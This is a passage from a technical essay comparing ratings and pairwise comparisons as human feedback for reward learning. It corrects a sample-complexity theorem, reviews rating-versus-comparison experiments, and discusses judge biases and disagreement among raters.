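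To derive the ratio, let Δ be the gap between the two actions in biased reward and let L = log(1/δ). The better action wins each comparison with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), which is about ½ + Δ/4 when Δ is small. The learner may pick the wrong action if the better one wins at most half of n comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²) ≈ exp(−nΔ²/8), so about 8L/Δ² comparisons are enough.

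With n ratings split evenly between the two actions, the difference between their average ratings has variance 4σ²/n. The chance that the worse action comes out ahead is at most exp(−nΔ²/(8σ²)), so 8σ²L/Δ² ratings are enough. This is σ² times the number of comparisons needed, so the two kinds of feedback break even near σ² = 1, not 4.

| For small gaps | Proof by Ji and colleagues | Consistent calculation |
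|---|---|---|
| Comparisons needed | 16L/Δ² | 8L/Δ² |
| Ratings needed | σ²L/Δ² | 8σ²L/Δ² |
| Ratings ÷ comparisons | σ²/16 | σ² |

Ji et al. undercount the ratings by a factor of 8 because they drop a factor of 4 when applying Hoeffding's inequality and then count the ratings of only one of the two actions. They use a looser bound for comparisons, which doubles the number needed. Their formula for the ratio tends to σ²/16 as the gap shrinks, so the limit they state, σ²/4, is four times too high even without correcting these counts.

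The theorem's main conclusion still holds after the correction. The number of labels needed grows as 1/Δ² for both ratings and comparisons, so a bias that shrinks the gap Δ raises both numbers by the same factor. Ratings between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so they still need at most about a quarter as many labels as comparisons.

In the two-action example from the discussion of ratings, the true rewards are 0 and 0.1, and an unbiased person picks the better action 52.5% of the time. After 10,000 comparisons, the better action's lead is five standard errors, and the learner picks the wrong action less than once in a million times. If h̄(r) = r², the gap in biased reward is 0.01 and the better action wins only 50.25% of the time. Its lead after 10,000 comparisons is then half a standard error, and the learner picks the wrong action 31% of the time, the same rate as with 10,000 ratings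 from the quadratic rater whose noise had variance 1.

The slow n^(-1/4) rate also carries over, by the same argument as for ratings. Theorem 4's 1/√n rate therefore depends on the absence of bias, not on the use of comparisons.

### What counts as equal noise

Theorem 5 lets the noise in ratings vary but fixes the noise in comparisons, because the BTL formula has no noise parameter. If people were more consistent, so that the reward difference in the formula were multiplied by 5, a perfect reply would beat a worthless one 99.3% of the time instead of 73%. For small reward differences, the number of comparisons needed would fall by a factor of 25, and the break-even variance would fall from 1 to 0.04. Ratings with a standard deviation above 0.2, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, would then require more labels than comparisons would. Whether ratings need fewer labels under equal bias therefore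 depends on how consistent people are at rating and at comparing.

One way to equalise the noise is to trace both kinds of feedback to the same perceptions. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) describes a standard interpretation of preference models, in which a person perceives the value of each reply as its reward plus random noise and picks the reply with the higher perceived value. For the BTL model, the noise on each reply can follow a Gumbel distribution with variance π²/6, or about 1.64.

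If the person reported the perceived values as ratings instead, the learner would need about 13.2L/Δ² ratings, more than the 8L/Δ² comparisons. But each comparison involves judging two replies, so the total is 16L/Δ² judgements, slightly more than with ratings. If reading the replies takes most of the time, ratings are faster to collect.

Ratings win this count for a general reason. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by putting them in order. If ratings and comparisons had the same noise, no method that uses comparisons could therefore beat the best method that uses ratings. They also report experiments in which the noise differs.

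### When the fitted model is wrong

A learner that fits the ordinary BTL model to biased comparisons has the wrong model of how choices depend on true reward. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that, with enough data, such a learner finds the BTL model whose choice probabilities are closest to people's actual ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If people choose according to the biased BTL model, an ordinary BTL model with h̄(r) in place of r matches their choice probabilities exactly, so the learner recovers the biased rewards up to an additive constant. Since h̄ is increasing, the best reply to each prompt stays the same.

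Recent work by Kallus relaxes a different assumption, that the link function is known. This function turns a difference in reward into the probability that one reply is preferred to another. It is the logistic curve in the BTL model, but Kallus allows any increasing curve. His methods learn a policy that must stay within a set distance of a reference policy, and they converge to the best such policy if the replies in the data are varied enough.

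Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating reward differences. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, people compare batches of results from the old and new versions, and the algorithm moves the policy in whichever direction wins a majority vote. It needs fresh comparisons at every step, and Zhang and Ying prove only that it approaches a policy that no small change noticeably improves.

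Neither approach covers the biased BTL model, because both assume that equal differences in true reward give equal chances of being preferred. With h̄(r) = r², a reply worth 0.1 beats one worth 0 in 50.25% of comparisons, while a reply worth 1 beats one worth 0.9 in 54.7%. No method could remove this bias using comparisons alone, because a biased person with true reward r makes the same choices as an unbiased person whose true reward is h̄(r).

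Knowing only the order of the rewards is enough when every action has a fixed reward, but not when outcomes are random. Wang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, in which people prefer the best to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80%, and the best to the worst 90.3%. These figures fit a logistic link with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, but they fit another link equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Suppose one action leads to the best outcome with probability 0.61 and otherwise to the worst, while another always leads to the middle one. (The printed proof swaps 0.61 and 0.39, which makes the example fail.) The first action's expected reward is −0.024 under the logistic link and +0.005 under the other, so the better action depends on the link, which comparison data cannot identify.

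Bias can cause the same problem when a learner cannot choose separately for each prompt. Suppose it must use one of two styles for all its replies. The first has a reward of 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the second has a reward of 0.6 on every prompt. The second is better, with an average of 0.6 against 0.5. But under h̄(r) = r², its average falls to 0.36 while the first style's stays at 0.5, so a learner that maximises the recovered rewards picks the worse style, no matter how many comparisons it has.

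## Do people compare with less bias than they rate?

Ji and colleagues suggest that people show less bias and noise when they compare options than when they rate them. They base this on the success of systems trained on comparisons, not on human judgements they collected. Experiments in which people gave both kinds of feedback are better evidence.

The argument that comparisons cannot beat equally noisy ratings, because anyone can put two ratings in order, applies the data-processing inequality. This theorem states that no computation on data can add information about whatever produced the data. Comparisons can carry more information than ratings only if people don't choose by privately rating each reply and picking the higher, or if their reported ratings lose some of the information in their private impressions. Rounding, for example, can lead a person to give both replies a 4 even though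 they find one slightly better.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested the argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The researchers randomly assigned each task's 100 participants to either give numerical answers or choose between pairs of items. They converted the numerical answers into choices by ordering each person's consecutive answers, counting a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those two tasks "error" means how often participants disagreed with one another.

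The follow-up paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, contains revised error rates. The two papers probably use the same data, since the completion times for five of the seven tasks are identical.

| Task | Comparisons (2014) | Ratings (2014) | Comparisons (2015) | Ratings (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
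| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

Comparisons had a lower error than ratings in all seven tasks in 2014, but in only six after the revision, and the gap for distances shrank from 29 points to 3. Some of the remaining gaps are too small to mean much. The spelling task used eight texts, so the 50 or so people in each group made at most 350 choices between consecutive texts. Even if all those choices were independent, the difference between the two error rates would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, and the observed difference is only 2. The 11-point gap for circles is much harder to explain by chance. Participants also finished the comparison version of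 every task sooner, although the times are for whole tasks, not single answers.

These error rates mostly measure noise. An increasing distortion of the scale, like Ji and colleagues' expected bias function, doesn't change which of one person's two answers is higher. For example, someone who guesses double the true age for every photograph still puts two photographs in the right order. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people compare with less noise than they rate, at least in some tasks, but it hardly tests bias. A direct test would plot people's average answers against the correct ones, which is possible for the five tasks that have correct answers.

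For three of the tasks, the follow-up also estimated the items' values by pooling the answers of five randomly chosen people at a time. Ratings gave slightly more accurate values for spelling mistakes, while comparisons gave more accurate values for distances and piano notes. But comparisons ordered the items better in all three tasks. Their rank correlation with the truth was 0.28 for spelling (versus 0.13 for ratings), 0.55 for distances (versus 0.09) and 0.51 for notes (versus 0.30). The order matters in a bandit because the learner only has to find the best action.

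Both papers also give a rule for choosing between the two kinds of feedback, assuming Gaussian noise. If n ratings are spread evenly over d items, each item gets n/d ratings, and the squared error per item is σ_c²d/n, where σ_c is the standard deviation of the noise in a rating. If n comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, the error is proportional to d/n, to the variance σ² of the noise in a comparison, and to a factor that depends on how widely the items' qualities range relative to σ. As in Theorem 4, the range matters because choices between very unequal items reveal little about the size of the gap between them. Both errors are proportional to d/n, so the choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities.

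The proven bounds on that factor are too loose to settle most real cases. If every quality lies within one σ of the average, ratings must be more than 100 times as noisy as comparisons before the 2014 bounds guarantee that comparisons are better, and less than 1/237 as noisy before they guarantee that ratings are better. More practically, Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few answers of each kind on items with known values and measuring the noise.

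### Ratings and comparisons of text

Early work on language gave comparisons less support. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had 16 students rate 800 machine translations on a five-point scale and 14 students compare the same translations in pairs. Agreement between students was about the same in both tasks. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. When students saw an item twice, their answers were more consistent for comparisons than for ratings (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

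Reward models trained on the ratings correlated better with translation quality (0.22) than those trained on comparisons (0.13). They also improved the translation system slightly more. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. Human error probably doesn't explain this difference. The gap in correlation was at least as large when Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the students' judgements with simulated ones computed from reference translations, at 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons. Two years later, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) noted that researchers had promoted comparisons for summarisation and language modelling without evaluating how reliable they were.

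Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons independently for 500 pairs of chatbot replies. When they ranked the replies in each pair by rating, the ranking disagreed with the comparison for 59.4% of pairs. Most of these disagreements were mild, with a tie in one kind of feedback and a winner in the other (45% of all pairs). The two kinds of feedback favored opposite replies in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs where neither gave a tie.

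Ratings and comparisons disagreed 59.4% of the time, but people also disagree with each other when they all compare. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Scoring ratings against comparisons in the same way gives 40.6 + 45/2 = 63.1%. Switching from ratings to comparisons therefore changed the verdicts about as much as switching to another person did.

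Which trained system looked better also depended on whether people rated or compared the replies. Bansal's team trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared the chosen replies with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained system won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained one 39.2%. When people rated the replies instead, the rating-trained system was ahead by less than a point. The comparison-trained system also had nearly twice as many training labels. InstructGPT's success in head-to-head comparisons may be partly because people judged it in the same format as its training data.

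Nvidia collected the most closely matched ratings and preferences. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had annotators rate two replies to each prompt on a five-point scale, then choose the better one and mark it as slightly better, better or much better. On RewardBench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two replies, a model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. One trained on the choices alone scored 91.5%, and one that gave stronger preferences more weight scored 92.7%. The team concluded that the format matters little if training uses all the information in the data.

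But these annotators rated both replies before comparing them, so the design can't show how they would have compared them without rating first. The team also dropped pairs with strong disagreement or no clear preference before training on the comparisons. The annotators chose the second reply more often than the first (41.6% to 36.5%) and also rated it higher more often (39.3% to 33.9%). If this lean comes from the order of presentation and not from better second replies, comparing did not remove it.

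Rounding can hide many preferences. In the same data, when two replies had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports a related result for rubrics, which award points for separate criteria. Annotators scored outputs of deliberately different quality, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion were ties. Overall scores covered the full range, so a habit of giving everything high marks does not explain the ties.

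### Biases that comparing can make worse

Comparing can also introduce errors that rating avoids. When two replies are equally good, a judge who has to choose may do so based on something irrelevant, such as tone. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that AI judges favoured wordy and authoritative text more strongly when they compared outputs than when they scored each one alone. The researchers reduced the problem by having the judge assess each output separately before comparing them.

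Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured the effect with four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They rewrote the reply that a model had judged worse to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, then had the model judge the pair again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the model compared the replies and 9% when it rated them. In another test, the models were supposed to consider only whether the replies followed the formatting instructions, and both replies followed all of them. The models correctly gave both replies the same rating in 85% to 93% of these pairs, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them.

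People may not behave like these models. In Bansal and colleagues' human comparisons, the preferred replies were not longer on average than the rejected ones. Still, a preference for assertive wording is the kind of bias that Ji and colleagues' model excludes.

Another possible source of bias is the rater's condition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to stressful or distressing work changes what annotators reward. A bad mood that lowers every rating by the same amount cancels out in a comparison, but a mood that makes comforting replies more attractive still biases the choice. If many annotators work under the same conditions, averaging their choices won't remove this bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measurements, and they note that preference datasets rarely record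 anything about the rater's state.

### Collecting both

The two kinds of feedback have different weaknesses, so some researchers combine them. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose value the method learns along with the others. In the first simulations, where ratings and comparisons cost the same and the items to compare were chosen at random from a set of 100, combining them had no advantage.

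Mixing ratings and comparisons helped when the researchers changed the simulations to give the most weight to accuracy on the best items, draw the items' values from a distribution with a few extreme ones, and use early ratings to decide which items to compare. In one such simulation, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, and the method was told which of five groups each item belonged to. With the largest budget, ratings alone and comparisons alone each reached a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the true values, while a mixture reached more than 0.9. Results were about the same for any split that gave ratings and comparisons at least 10% of the budget each.

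Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, similarly recommend finding the best few items in a large pool by first using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to get a rough picture, then using comparisons to separate the leading candidates. They also warn that ratings can look more useful than they are, because ratings reveal the average quality of the pool, which doesn't help rank the items.

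Both results come from simulated people. The Nvidia data offer some evidence from real people. A reward model trained on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7% on RewardBench, 0.7 points more than a model trained on ratings alone.

### When raters want different things

All this assumes, as Ji and colleagues do, a single true reward that every rater perceives with some error. But raters may want different things, and they often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more on law than on the arts, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste.

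Suppose three raters value two replies as follows.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Rater 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Rater 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.63 |

If all three always choose the reply they prefer, A wins by two votes to one. If they report these values as ratings, B wins easily. The votes would be the same if raters 1 and 2 strongly preferred A and rater 3 only slightly preferred B, so no method could recover the averages from such votes, however many there were.

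Inconsistent raters reveal more about how strong their preferences are, because they waver more when a preference is weak. Under the BTL model, raters 1 and 2 choose A 52.5% of the time and rater 3 chooses it 31% of the time, so B wins 54.7% of the pooled comparisons. If the raters were more consistent, with reward differences in the formula more than about 11 times as large, A would be ahead again.

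With three or more replies, the outcome also depends on which replies are in the dataset. Fitting a BTL model by maximum likelihood makes each reply's expected number of wins under the model equal its actual number. If people compare every pair equally often, a higher fitted reward means more expected wins, so the model ranks replies by total wins, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count.

Suppose five raters always choose the reply they prefer. Three rank the replies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three votes to two, but over all pairs B has seven wins (two against A and five against C), while A has six and C has two. The fitted model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A. The learner would have picked A if C had never been in the data.

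Methods that estimate each rater's reliability can make matters worse for a minority. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward difference in the BTL formula by a number for each rater. The number ranges from 1 for an ideal rater, through 0 for one who clicks at random, to −1 for one who deliberately answers wrongly. Their method learns these numbers together with the rewards and handles spam well, but it assumes that everyone shares the same rewards. A sincere rater who disagrees with the majority on most pairs can therefore receive a negative number, and the method then counts each of that rater's choices as evidence for the opposite preference.

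Ratings can show how strongly people feel, but only if people use the scale in the same way. Rater 3 may care no more than the others but prefer extreme numbers, in which case averaging gives Rater 3's scores too much influence. In the translation experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues found signs that people favoured different parts of the scale. When they subtracted each person's average rating and divided by that person's standard deviation, agreement rose from 0.23 to 0.28.

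This correction also removes real differences in how much people care. For the three raters above, it turns every preferred reply into +1 and every other reply into −1. Reply A then averages +1/3 and reply B −1/3, so A wins, as it does in the majority vote. Subtracting only each rater's average would keep B ahead, but it would not correct for rater 3's possible tendency to use extreme numbers.
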